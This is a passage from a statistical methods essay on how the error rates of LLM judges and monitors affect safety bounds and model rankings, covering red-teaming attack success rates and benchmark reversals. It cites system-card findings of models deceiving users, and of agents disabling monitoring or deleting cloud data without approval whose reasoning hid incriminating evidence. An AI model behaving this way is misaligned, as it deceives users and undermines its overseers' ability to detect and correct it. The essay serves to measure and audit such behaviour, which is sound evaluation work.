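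If the judge's long-run flag rate is p, the chance of no flags in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical evidence, also recommends it, but advises them to check first how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm.

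A tipping sensitivity combines the sample size with the thoroughness of the search. The judge flags at least a share Se·θ of all outputs, so with 95% confidence Se·θ is below 3/n. Setting θ equal to the limit gives

Se* ≈ 3/(nτ)

This again assumes perfect specificity, the worst case.

If a judge flags none of 3,000 outputs and the limit on harmful outputs is 1%, the tipping sensitivity is 3/(3,000 × 0.01) = 0.10. A model at the limit would produce about 30 harmful outputs, and a judge that catches one in ten would flag three of them on average and none about 5% of the time. The developer therefore only has to defend the claim that the judge catches more than a tenth of harmful outputs.

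With a limit of 0.1%, the tipping sensitivity for the same result is 1.0, so the conclusion loses its 95% support if the judge misses any appreciable share of harms. A model at that limit would produce about three harmful outputs in 3,000 on average, and about one sample of that size in twenty would contain none.

| Outputs, none flagged | Limit 10% | Limit 1% | Limit 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | none is high enough | none is high enough |
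| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.30 | none is high enough |
| 3,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 30,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

In the earlier example with 60 flags, collecting more outputs could not lower the tipping sensitivity below 0.60. Here it keeps falling as more outputs are collected, as long as the judge flags none of them. A large enough sample can therefore make up for a poor judge, provided the judge's sensitivity is above zero.

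Veterinary researchers use the same calculation to show that a region is free of a cattle disease. Meletis and colleagues give the chance of detecting at least one case as 1 − (1 − p*·Se)ⁿ, where p* is the lowest prevalence the disease would have if it were present. Requiring a 95% chance of detection gives the tipping formula, with p* in place of τ. Veterinary researchers can usually treat specificity as perfect because vets investigate each positive result until they confirm or dismiss it. A developer with only a few flags can do the same. If the judge flags five outputs in 3,000 and people find all five harmless, the number of confirmed harms is zero and the tipping sensitivity for a 1% limit is still 0.10.

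Work on language models often ignores the judge's sensitivity. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute exact bounds on the chance that a model answers a given prompt harmfully, including when no sampled answer is harmful. They assume a "safety oracle", a classifier or human moderator whose labels are treated as correct, and describe this assumption as standard. If a real classifier supplies the labels, their upper bound applies to the rate at which it flags answers. If that classifier catches only half of the harmful answers, the upper bound on harm is twice as high.

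### The ordering agent's 100 silent rounds

Suppose the coffee brand had concluded from the second batch that fewer than 10% of rounds contain a defect. With 100 rounds and no flags, the tipping sensitivity is 30%, and the gate's measured sensitivity was between 0 and 14%. The whole interval is below the tipping point, so the absence of flags does not support the conclusion. Even at a sensitivity of 14%, the defect rate could be as high as 21%. The two annotators found defects in 11% and 19% of the rounds they read, which suggests that the conclusion would also have been false.

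The units do not match, since 0.30 is a share of defective rounds and the 14% is a share of distinct defects. This matters less here than in the 10% example because the gate flagged no rounds, so it caught none of the defective ones, however many there were. The number of defective rounds affects only the upper end of the interval. If only ten rounds contained all 23 defects, the same method would put the upper end at 28%, still slightly below the tipping point.

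The figure of 0.30 also depends on the 100 rounds being independent, but the test generator drew them from 34 scenario families, such as cancellations and large group orders. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives the usual adjustment, which divides the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With three rounds per family and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 100 rounds are equivalent to about 71 independent ones, and the tipping sensitivity rises to 0.42.

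### Whether a silent judge permits any bound

Zhang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the second batch. They argue that someone given a flag rate of zero "cannot bound the true rate at all without independent (human) data", because the Rogan-Gladen formula then gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is.

This is true of the point estimate, but an upper bound can be calculated from a count of zero. In *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, a survey of coronavirus infection in England, Riley, Atchison and colleagues (2021) considered a local area where all 476 swabs came back negative. Assuming a sensitivity of 65% and perfect specificity, they could exclude a prevalence above 1.2% with 95% confidence. The rule of three gives 1.0%; the higher figure fits a two-sided interval, which replaces the 3 with about 3.7. They chose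 65% because the test detected about 70% of infections in clinics and people swabbing themselves at home would probably do a little worse.

So a judge that flagged nothing does permit a bound if someone can defend a minimum value for its sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues could fairly reply that the 70% was itself independent data, and the minimum for an AI judge will usually depend on human labels too. But those labels can come from an earlier validation study, so nobody has to relabel the outputs under evaluation.

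When the tipping sensitivity is low, a small study may be enough to show that the judge exceeds it. In the example with 3,000 outputs and a 1% limit, the developer could run 20 outputs known to be harmful through the judge. If the judge flags five, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is just over 0.10, slightly above the tipping point. Each of the two bounds can be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined conclusion has up to a 10% chance of error. The 20 outputs would also have to resemble the harms that the model actually produces.

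No such floor exists for the ordering agent's gate, because it ignores the judge's findings. Its sensitivity is zero by design for any defect that does not crash the agent or violate a hard-coded rule. With perfect specificity, the Rogan-Gladen formula becomes zero divided by zero, and 100,000 rounds without a flag would provide no more information about those defects than 100 did. Zhang and colleagues are right about their gate, but they could establish this only by checking how it worked. A developer who tests known defects should therefore run them through the whole system, including the final pass/fail step. Testing the judge alone would have produced many bug notes without showing that the gate ignored them.

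## Two models ranked by attack success rate

Many safety claims compare two models. A company may want to choose the safer of two chatbots, or a developer may want to show that its new model is safer than its last. The evidence often comes from red teaming, in which testers send each model adversarial prompts meant to make it misbehave. A judge decides whether each attempt worked. The attack success rate is the share of attempts the judge counts as successful, which is the flag rate, p, on adversarial prompts.

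Say the judge flags 2% of model A's responses and 3% of model B's, and the developer concludes that A is safer. Nobody knows the judge's error rates.

### Equal errors cannot reverse the order

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, the flag-rate equation, p = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ), holds for each with the same Se and Sp. Subtracting B's equation from A's cancels the constant 1 − Sp and leaves pA − pB = (Se + Sp − 1)(θA − θB). The bracket is Youden's J, so

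θA − θB = (pA − pB) / J

When J is positive, the observed and true gaps have the same sign, so errors of this kind can't reverse the ranking. Since J is at most 1, the true gap is at least as large as the observed one. A gap of one percentage point in flag rates means a gap of 1.28 points in harm rates if J is 0.78, and two points if J is 0.5. Apart from sampling error, the developer can therefore defend the ranking without knowing the judge's exact accuracy, as long as the judge is better than chance and equally accurate on both models.

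*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation and describes the judge as a linear filter that scales the true difference by J. It lists the assumption of equal error rates among its limitations.

Unlike the gap, the ratio between the models' true rates does not depend on the judge's sensitivity. The ratio is θA/θB = (pA − f)/(pB − f), where f is the false positive rate, 1 − Sp. B is 1.5 times as harmful as A if the judge raises no false alarms, and twice as harmful if it wrongly flags 1% of each model's harmless responses.

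Even when the errors are equal, a small J can shrink the expected gap enough for chance to reverse the observed order. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge with the highest J. In their simulation of 100,000 scenarios, this rule picked the best judge for ranking models 75% of the time, against 68% for plain accuracy. But J doesn't account for the noise around the gap. One of their examples compares a judge with a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975 with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.20 and never raises a false alarm. They prefer the first because its J is 0.225 rather than 0.20. To separate models with harm rates of 2% and 3%, however, the first judge would need about 45,000 responses from each model before the expected gap reached 1.96 standard errors, while the second would need about 9,600. The simulation drew false positive rates evenly from 0 to 1 and harm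 rates from 1% to 50%, so it seldom covered rare harms scored by judges with very high specificity.

The no-reversal result also depends on what the attack success rate counts. Many studies try each prompt several times and count it as a success if any response is harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a published comparison that allowed one attack method 392 responses per prompt and the other only one. A prompt that works on 1% of tries has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

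Repeated tries also affect the judge's errors. For example, a judge might catch half of all harmful responses, whichever model wrote them, and never raise a false alarm. Each model gets ten tries per prompt. The first model responds harmfully to 30% of the prompts, and does so on every try. The second responds harmfully to 40% of the prompts, but only once in the ten tries. The judge has ten chances to catch the first model on each of those prompts and will flag nearly all of them, for an attack success rate of about 30%. It has only one chance with the second model and will flag half of the prompts, for a rate of 20%. The second model looks safer despite its higher true rate because the attack success rate counts prompts, and the judge is more likely to flag a prompt that drew ten harmful responses than a prompt that drew one, even though its sensitivity to a single response is the same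 for both models.

### Errors that differ between the models

A reversal requires differential error, in either sensitivity or specificity, for the unit that the rate counts. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to each model separately and setting the two harm rates equal gives the tipping condition:

(pA − fA) / (SeA − fA) = (pB − fB) / (SeB − fB)

Model A is safer as long as the left side is smaller.

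With no false positives, the condition reduces to SeA/SeB = pA/pB, which is 2/3 when the judge flags 2% of A's responses and 3% of B's. If the judge catches 90% of B's harmful responses but only 60% of A's, both models have a harm rate of 3.3%. If it catches fewer than 60% of A's and still 90% of B's, B is safer.

A difference of about one percentage point in the judge's false positive rate can erase the gap between the models, whereas it takes a difference of 30 points in sensitivity. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful responses from both models and wrongly flags none of A's harmless responses. A's true harm rate is then 2.22%, and B's is the same if the judge wrongly flags about 1.02% of B's harmless responses. In 10,000 responses from B, that means 200 correct flags and 100 false ones.

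The two kinds of error can also combine. The table keeps the judge's sensitivity on B at 0.90 and shows how low its sensitivity on A would have to be for the two models to tie.

| False positive rate on A | False positive rate on B | Tipping sensitivity on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.54 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.72 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.89 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.46 |

False alarms that affect both models equally make the ranking harder to overturn, because they make up a larger share of A's flags than of B's. False alarms on B alone make it easier to overturn.

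Epidemiologists face this problem when they compare people with and without an exposure and the diagnosis may be more accurate in one group. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) gives a bound that replaces the four error rates with one number. Because B's flag rate is 1.5 times A's, the two models can have the same true attack success rate only if the judge's sensitivity or its false positive rate is at least 1.5 times as high on B as on A.

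At a tie, both models have the same harm rate θ, so A's flag rate is SeA·θ + fA(1 − θ) and B's is SeB·θ + fB(1 − θ). If SeB were less than 1.5 times SeA, and fB no more than 1.5 times fA, B's flag rate would be less than 1.5 times A's. But it is exactly 1.5 times A's, so at least one of the ratios SeB/SeA and fB/fA must be 1.5 or more. The same is true for a full reversal, provided the judge does better than chance on B.

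Meeting the bound is necessary for a tie but not sufficient. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.01% of A's harmless responses and 0.02% of B's. The rates differ by a factor of 2, which exceeds 1.5, but errors this rare have almost no effect on the ranking.

VanderWeele and Li recommend reporting a second figure, for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no difference. Their example is a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru, in which those with little social support during pregnancy had 1.51 times the odds of depression, with a 95% interval starting at 1.03. It would take moderately strong differential error to explain away the estimate, but only very slight error to extend the interval to include no association.

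With 10,000 responses each from models A and B, the 95% interval for the ratio of their flag rates runs from 1.26 to 1.79. If the judge produces no false positives, the cautious tipping point for the ratio of sensitivities is therefore 0.80 rather than 0.67. With 1,000 responses each, the interval starts at 0.86, so the data do not establish the ranking even if the judge has the same error rates on both models.

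### Plotting four unknown error rates

Many combinations of the four error rates produce a tie, so an analysis that varies each rate separately is hard to interpret, as VanderWeele and Li point out. To plot the results, an analyst must reduce the four rates to two numbers, and every way of doing this loses some information.

| Axes | Tipping line for flag rates of 2% and 3% | What the plot hides |
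|---|---|---|
| SeA and SeB | SeA is two thirds of SeB, with no false positives | False alarms |
| SeB − SeA and fB − fA | From 30 points of sensitivity to 1.02 points of false positives, if SeB is 0.90 | How sensitive the judge is overall |
| SeA/SeB and fB/fA | No single line | How common false alarms are |
| SeA/SeB and fB − fA | From a ratio of 0.67 to a difference of about one point | False alarms shared by both models |

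Plotting the difference between the judge's sensitivities on the two models is misleading because the same difference can have different effects on the ranking. With no false positives, a 15-point gap leaves the ranking intact if the sensitivities are 0.90 and 0.75, but produces a tie if they are 0.45 and 0.30. Plotting the ratio of the false positive rates is misleading for the same reason. If both sensitivities are 0.90, false positive rates of 0.01% on A and 0.02% on B change almost nothing, while rates of 1% and 2% bring the harm rates to 1.12% and 1.14%.

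A ratio for sensitivity and a difference for false positives work better together. When harms are rare, the models are tied if, approximately,

SeA/SeB = (pA − fA) / (pB − fB)

With no false alarms on A, the tipping ratio is 2/(3 − d), where d is the extra false positive rate on B in percentage points. The ratio rises from 0.67 when d is 0 to 0.80 when d is 0.5 and 1 when d is 1. False alarms shared by both models lower the ratio over that range, so the line that assumes none on A (fA = 0) is the cautious one. The approximation is inaccurate when harms are common, as they often are on adversarial prompts, and the analyst then has to draw separate lines for different assumed sensitivities.

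### The same accuracy on both models

Showing that the judge is equally accurate on both models does not rule out differential error. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%.

These figures determine the error rates. Half the responses are harmful, so accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and 80% accuracy means Se − f is 0.6. The flag rate is the average of Se and f. For the system at 46%, Se + f is therefore 0.92, which gives a sensitivity of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16. For the system at 60%, Se + f is 1.20, which gives a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30.

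J is 0.6 for both systems, so comparing it would not reveal the problem either. The judge flags the second system's responses more readily, whether they are harmful or not. With these error rates, the second system could have a measured attack success rate of 55%, nine points above the other's, and still be safer, with a true rate of 42%.

When the two models' true attack success rates are equal, the false gap is θ(SeB − SeA) + (1 − θ)(fB − fA). Here the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate each differ by 0.14 between the models, and each difference adds seven points to the gap. If only 2% of responses were harmful, the difference in false positive rates would account for nearly all of the gap.

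Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system, which they say red-teaming studies rarely do. Evaluators would have to report sensitivity and specificity, since overall accuracy can hide a difference like this one.

Developers sometimes suspect differential error in their own results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate more facts than the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI believes that removing personal details from the test conversations may have caused false positives, and that these may have affected the two models differently.

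Chouldechova and colleagues cite another case, in which changing the judge reversed the ranking. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion scored an attack on two of Anthropic's models with both a rule-based judge and a ChatGPT judge.

| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

If two judges each had the same error rates on both models and did better than chance, they would rank the models in the same order. These two judges disagree, so, sampling error aside, at least one of them had different error rates on the two models. VanderWeele and Li's bound gives the minimum size of that difference. If Haiku is at least as vulnerable as Sonnet, the rule-based judge's sensitivity or false positive rate was at least 40/24, or 1.67, times as high on Sonnet as on Haiku. If Sonnet is at least as vulnerable as Haiku, the ChatGPT judge's sensitivity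 or false positive rate was at least 64/36, or 1.78, times as high on Haiku as on Sonnet. At least one of these cases must hold, and both factors are larger than the 1.5 that would be enough to overturn the ranking of models A and B.

Chance weakens this conclusion if there were few prompts. With 50, for example, the rule-based judge's gap of 16 points could well be luck, though the ChatGPT judge's gap of 28 points probably would not be. The figures also cannot show which judge was closer to the truth. (*Measured reversals*, where researchers have human or reference labels to settle the order, are stronger evidence.)

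### OpenAI's deception monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives enough information to work out a tipping point for a real comparison. OpenAI used a monitor to check each model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, for signs that the model was deceiving the user. Across a large set of conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older model, o3, and about 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. A positive here is a deceptive response.

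If the monitor produces no false positives, the ranking reverses when its sensitivity on gpt-5-thinking is less than 2.1/4.8, or 44%, of its sensitivity on o3. OpenAI estimated the monitor's recall (another name for sensitivity) at 84% on an internal dataset. If its sensitivity on o3 is also 84%, the ranking reverses when its sensitivity on gpt-5-thinking is below about 37%.

OpenAI also estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags on that dataset were correct, which is its precision. Precision is harder to use than specificity because it depends on how common positives are in the data, as Collot and colleagues explain. If half of the internal dataset were deceptive, a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% would imply a false positive rate of about 20%. That rate cannot apply to real conversations, because the monitor flagged fewer than 5% of them. For the false positive rate to be 2.1% or lower,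 no more than about 10% of the dataset could be deceptive, unless its honest conversations were harder to classify than ordinary ones.

Precision becomes more useful when someone measures it on the responses being compared. The share of responses that are both flagged and deceptive equals p × precision, and it also equals θ × sensitivity. So

θ = p × precision / sensitivity

This holds exactly at any rate of deception. If precision is 81% and sensitivity is 84% on both models, the true deception rates are 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking. But assuming equal precision is also an assumption about differential error. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.96% on o3 and 0.41% on gpt-5-thinking, because precision stays equal only if the judge wrongly flags the less deceptive model less often.

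If the monitor is equally sensitive on both models and every flag on gpt-5-thinking is correct, the models tie when only 44% of the flags on o3 are correct. The false positive rate would then be about 2.8% on o3 and zero on gpt-5-thinking. Smaller differences in precision and sensitivity can produce a tie if they occur together. For example, both deception rates would be about 3.4% if the monitor had 60% precision and 84% sensitivity on o3, but 95% precision and 58% sensitivity on gpt-5-thinking.

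These would still be large differences, and other results in the system card make them less likely. In tests designed to tempt the models into deception, OpenAI's classifiers labelled 17% of gpt-5-thinking's responses deceptive on coding tasks, compared with 47% of o3's. When OpenAI removed the image that a question was about, the rates were 9% for gpt-5-thinking and 87% for o3. If the classifier produced no false positives, the models could be equally deceptive on the missing-image test only if its sensitivity were about a tenth as high on gpt-5-thinking as on o3. In a section added to the card in 2026, OpenAI also reports that monitors could, on average, infer more from gpt-5-thinking's reasoning than from o3's, which is evidence against a sharp drop in sensitivity.

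The comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) involves much rarer behaviour. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continue the same 54,218 coding tasks in a simulation. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring systems or deleting cloud data without approval.

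If the monitor has no false positives, the ranking reverses when its sensitivity on Astra falls below 47% of its sensitivity on Sol. Treating the two sets of runs as independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of Sol's flag rate to Astra's starts at 1.43, which raises the cautious tipping point to 70%. If sensitivity were equal, 39 false positives on Sol and none on Astra would erase the gap. That is a false positive rate of 0.07% on Sol, a difference far too small for a validation set of ordinary size to detect.

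The monitor raised only 107 flags in total, so people could read all of them and measure its precision on each model directly. Reading the flags would not show whether the monitor missed more misbehaviour on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI identified misbehaviour from the models' chains of thought, and it reports that Astra's contain less incriminating information than those of earlier models.

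## Measured reversals: two models on MMLU-Pro, and agents with long task records

The clearest evidence that a judge has ranked two models in the wrong order comes from tasks with an answer key, a test suite or expert labels, because the right order is known. In these studies a positive is a correct answer or a completed task rather than a harmful output, but the algebra is the same. Sensitivity is the share of successes that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of failures that it rejects.

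### Gemma 3 against Qwen 2.5

Fiedler compared two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. A judge read each question and a model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the answer key. One third of the questions formed the validation set, and the rest formed the test set.

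Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the biology test questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 71.8%, but both judges ranked Qwen higher. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
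| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels for each model | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The third row represents a developer who has labelled the old model's answers and reuses the judge's error rates for a challenger. The corrected gap is then the raw gap divided by J. The Mistral judge's J on Qwen's answers was 0.382, so the corrected gap is −12.7 / 0.382, or about −33. Dividing by a positive number can't change the sign, so this correction widens the gap and leaves the models in the wrong order.

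The judge was far worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with a J of 0.094 for Gemma (interval −0.056 to 0.247). According to the paper's appendix, most of the difference was in sensitivity. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Specificity was poor for both, at 39.5% for Qwen and 34.8% for Gemma, though Fiedler stresses Gemma's low specificity in the discussion.

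### Why a small J magnifies a mismatch

If the judge's error rates are the same on both models, they shrink the true gap by a factor of J, and dividing by J reverses this. If the error rates differ, they also add a false component to the raw gap. That component was not shrunk by J, so dividing by J inflates it.

The size of the damage follows from the flag-rate equation. Suppose an analyst corrects a model's score using error rates Se₀ and Sp₀, measured on other outputs, when the judge's real rates on this model are Se and Sp. The judge accepts θ(Se − Se₀) + (1 − θ)(Sp₀ − Sp) more of the model's outputs than the analyst expects, and the correction divides this excess by J₀ = Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1:

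bias = [θ(Se − Se₀) + (1 − θ)(Sp₀ − Sp)] / J₀

For Gemma in biology, the numerator is 0.766 × (−0.242) + 0.234 × 0.047, or −0.174. Dividing by 0.383 gives a predicted bias of about −46 points. The shared correction actually put Gemma's accuracy at 24.4%, 52 points too low. Chance differences between the validation and test questions probably explain the difference between the predicted and actual errors. Fiedler also shows that any unbiased method that reuses one model's error rates for another has to divide by J, so changing the formula would not help.

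Using Gemma's own error rates removes the mismatch, but J is so small that a slight change in sensitivity greatly changes the implied accuracy. The judge accepted 69.9% of Gemma's answers, and its estimated false positive rate was 65.2%, which leaves a numerator of 4.7 points. The implied accuracy is 50% with a sensitivity of 0.746 and 98% with a sensitivity of 0.70.

A tipping-point calculation shows this problem. With the other three error rates held at their estimates, the two models tie when the judge's sensitivity on Gemma's answers is 0.733. The estimated sensitivity was 0.746, and its interval, 0.684 to 0.806, includes the tipping point. The validation data therefore cannot establish which model is better, and a report that gave the tipping point would not have ranked them.

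Prediction-powered inference did rank the two models correctly. When a judge is this weak, the method gives the judge's labels little weight and relies mostly on the known answers in the validation set. But both of its intervals in the table lie entirely above the true lead of 4.8 points. With half as many labels, the intervals were wider, and one of the two included the true lead.

### The difference in J as a warning sign

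Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with an interval for that difference. This diagnostic works well in biology, where J was 0.289 lower on Gemma than on Qwen with the Mistral judge (interval 0.125 to 0.456) and 0.347 lower with the other judge (0.190 to 0.505).

Mathematics was harder to diagnose because the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges. Gemma was truly ahead by 0.3 points, but the raw labels put it behind by 4.6 points with Mistral as judge and 3.8 with Gemma 4. The shared correction widened these gaps to 8.9 and 5.7 points, and all four intervals excluded zero. Correcting each model with its own error rates put Gemma behind by 3.7 and 0.8 points, with intervals that included the true difference. The prediction-powered estimates were within about one point of the true difference.

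Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates. One problem is that J adds sensitivity and specificity together. In mathematics, the Mistral judge's sensitivity was 6 points lower on Gemma, and the interval (2.1 to 9.9 points) excluded zero, but adding the much less certain difference in specificity hid this. About 74% of the answers were correct, so the sensitivity difference affected the ranking far more than the specificity difference did.

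A judge can also reach the right answer by luck. On law questions, the Mistral judge overstated both models' accuracy by 39 points, yet its raw gap of 2.5 points almost matched the true gap of 2.6. A judge with the same error rates for both models and a J of about 0.16, roughly what Fiedler measured, would have shown a gap of only 0.4 points.

### Errors that depend on the task record

Fiedler's judges graded short pieces of reasoning, but a judge of AI agents may have to read a record of dozens of actions on a website or in a code repository. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) examines a judge whose error rates on a record depend only on the record's features and outcome, not on which agent produced it. The judge's average error rates can still differ between agents, because the agents produce different kinds of records.

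In one reported example, three judges of web agents had sensitivities between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of the records, but between 0.18 and 0.48 on the longest third, which included runs that hit the step limit.

Take the judge based on GPT-4o, whose sensitivity fell from 0.884 to 0.364, and assume for simplicity that it never accepts a failure. Agent A completes 50% of its tasks, and three quarters of its successes have long records. Agent B completes 45%, and only a quarter of its successes have long records. (The two agents are invented.)

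| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 45% |
| Judge's average sensitivity | 0.494 | 0.754 |
| Raw judged success rate | 24.7% | 33.9% |
| Corrected with the average sensitivity, 0.624 | 39.6% | 54.4% |

The better agent ranks lower, and correcting with a shared sensitivity widens its deficit. Ameur and colleagues derive the same bias formula as above for error rates carried from one set of records to another, and use it to derive an exact condition for a reversal. Each agent's corrected estimate equals its true rate plus its bias. If A is truly better, the order reverses exactly when B's bias exceeds A's by more than A's true lead. Here A's bias is −10.4 points and B's is +9.4, a difference of 19.8, while A's true lead is 5.

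Ameur and colleagues took the figures for different record lengths from an earlier analysis that they neither cite nor reran, and no separate publication of it has turned up. The underlying data are public. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 records from four web agents, each labelled by experts as a success or a failure. It reports a sensitivity of 83% for its GPT-4o judge over all lengths, or 80% for a version that sees screenshots. An overall figure that high is compatible with 36% on long records only if few of the successes were long, so the long-record estimates may rest on a few dozen successes. The estimates also don't show that length itself misleads the judge, since long records may come from harder tasks, and Ameur and colleagues make no causal claim.

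*StepShield* (2026) tested detectors on a related measure, how promptly they catch an agent going rogue. Its LLM judge's score fell from 0.71 on records of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on records of 15 to 20 steps.

To test how much error carried-over error rates can cause, Ameur and colleagues built a semi-synthetic benchmark with four agents. They gave the correction exact error rates for the validation records, so a small validation set could not explain the errors. The correction was off by as much as 24.5 points for one agent, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 1.6% of the time. In 250 repetitions, it never ranked all four agents correctly. Because the benchmark was constructed, it can show how severe the failure may be but not how often it occurs in real evaluations.

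One remedy would be to measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of record. In another simulation, with 48 combinations of length, task type and tool use, this still left an average error of 7.7 points, even with 4,800 labelled records. Labelling a random 12% of each agent's own records, and using them to correct a model's predictions for the rest, reduced the error to about 2 points without requiring anyone to know why the judge errs.

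### Live judges on real agents

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) provides some of the tests with live judges and real agents that Ameur and colleagues say are still needed. One dataset comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks whether the final database is correct. On the retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71.1% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%, but GPT-6 Sol, as the judge, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points (interval 11.8 to 24.1).

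The reason was that all of Claude's conversations broke a rule in the task policy, which tells agents not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Fewer than half of GPT-4o's successful retail conversations broke it. The database check doesn't test for this, but Li prompted the judge to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in almost a third of those cases. It rejected 236 of GPT-4o's and never cited the rule. Measured against the database check, its sensitivity across the retail and airline tasks was about 10% on Claude and 32% on GPT-4o.

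Whether GPT-6 Sol was wrong depends on the standard. If the evaluation aims at full compliance with the policy, the judge may have been right and the database check too lenient. A developer has to choose the standard before discussing error rates, because sensitivity and specificity are defined only relative to a reference.

Li's largest dataset covers 35 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real software issues graded by running tests. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed patches, depending on the agent. On the same issues, all three judges accepted failed patches more often from stronger agents than from weaker ones. Li then compared successive versions of agents and corrected the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old one. The correction raised the average error in the score gap between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and it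 increased the error in 59 of 60 comparisons. On the AgentRewardBench records, the average error rose less, from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

However, confident reversals were rare. Li's three datasets contain 158 comparisons, each of two agents by one evaluator. Only the τ-bench case produced an interval entirely on the wrong side of zero when the reference had clearly established which agent was better. On SWE-bench, overconfidence was more common than reversal. In eight of the 60 comparisons, a judge found an improvement that the tests could not confirm.

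Differential error matters most when two agents have similar success rates or the judge is weak. On WebArena, one of the task collections in AgentRewardBench, experts gave the GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL agents success rates of 42.3% and 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge of Lù and colleagues gave them 50.0% and 52.6%, reversing their order. Huang (2026) found in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* that a GPT-4o-mini judge also changed the overall winner on AgentRewardBench from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-4o.

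By contrast, *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual test of agents, obtained the same ranking from three judges and from human labels, though only two of its seven evaluation functions use a judge. Huang calibrated two automatic evaluators on three agents and applied the calibration to a fourth. The calibrated predictions beat the raw labels in all eight tests. This need not contradict Li, because Huang scored predictions about individual records, and a calibration can improve most of those while still distorting a small gap between two agents.

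### Rank sets

When the judge's error rates are uncertain, an analyst can report every rank a model might hold, which Ameur and colleagues call a rank set. The analyst chooses a range of allowed error rates and calculates the lowest and highest true rate each model could have. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models that must be better than it, and its worst rank is the total number of models minus the number that must be worse.

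This example ranks three models by harm rate, with rank 1 the safest. Models A and B, from earlier, have flag rates of 2% and 3%, and a new model C has 6%. We assume there are no false positives or sampling error, and that the judge's sensitivity on each model can lie anywhere in a given range.

| Allowed sensitivity | Ranks for A | Ranks for B | Ranks for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
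| 0.55 to 0.90 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| 0.40 to 0.90 | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

In the second row, A's harm rate could be as high as 3.6% and B's as low as 3.3%, so either could be safer. C's is at least 6.7% and B's is at most 5.5%, so C must be the least safe.

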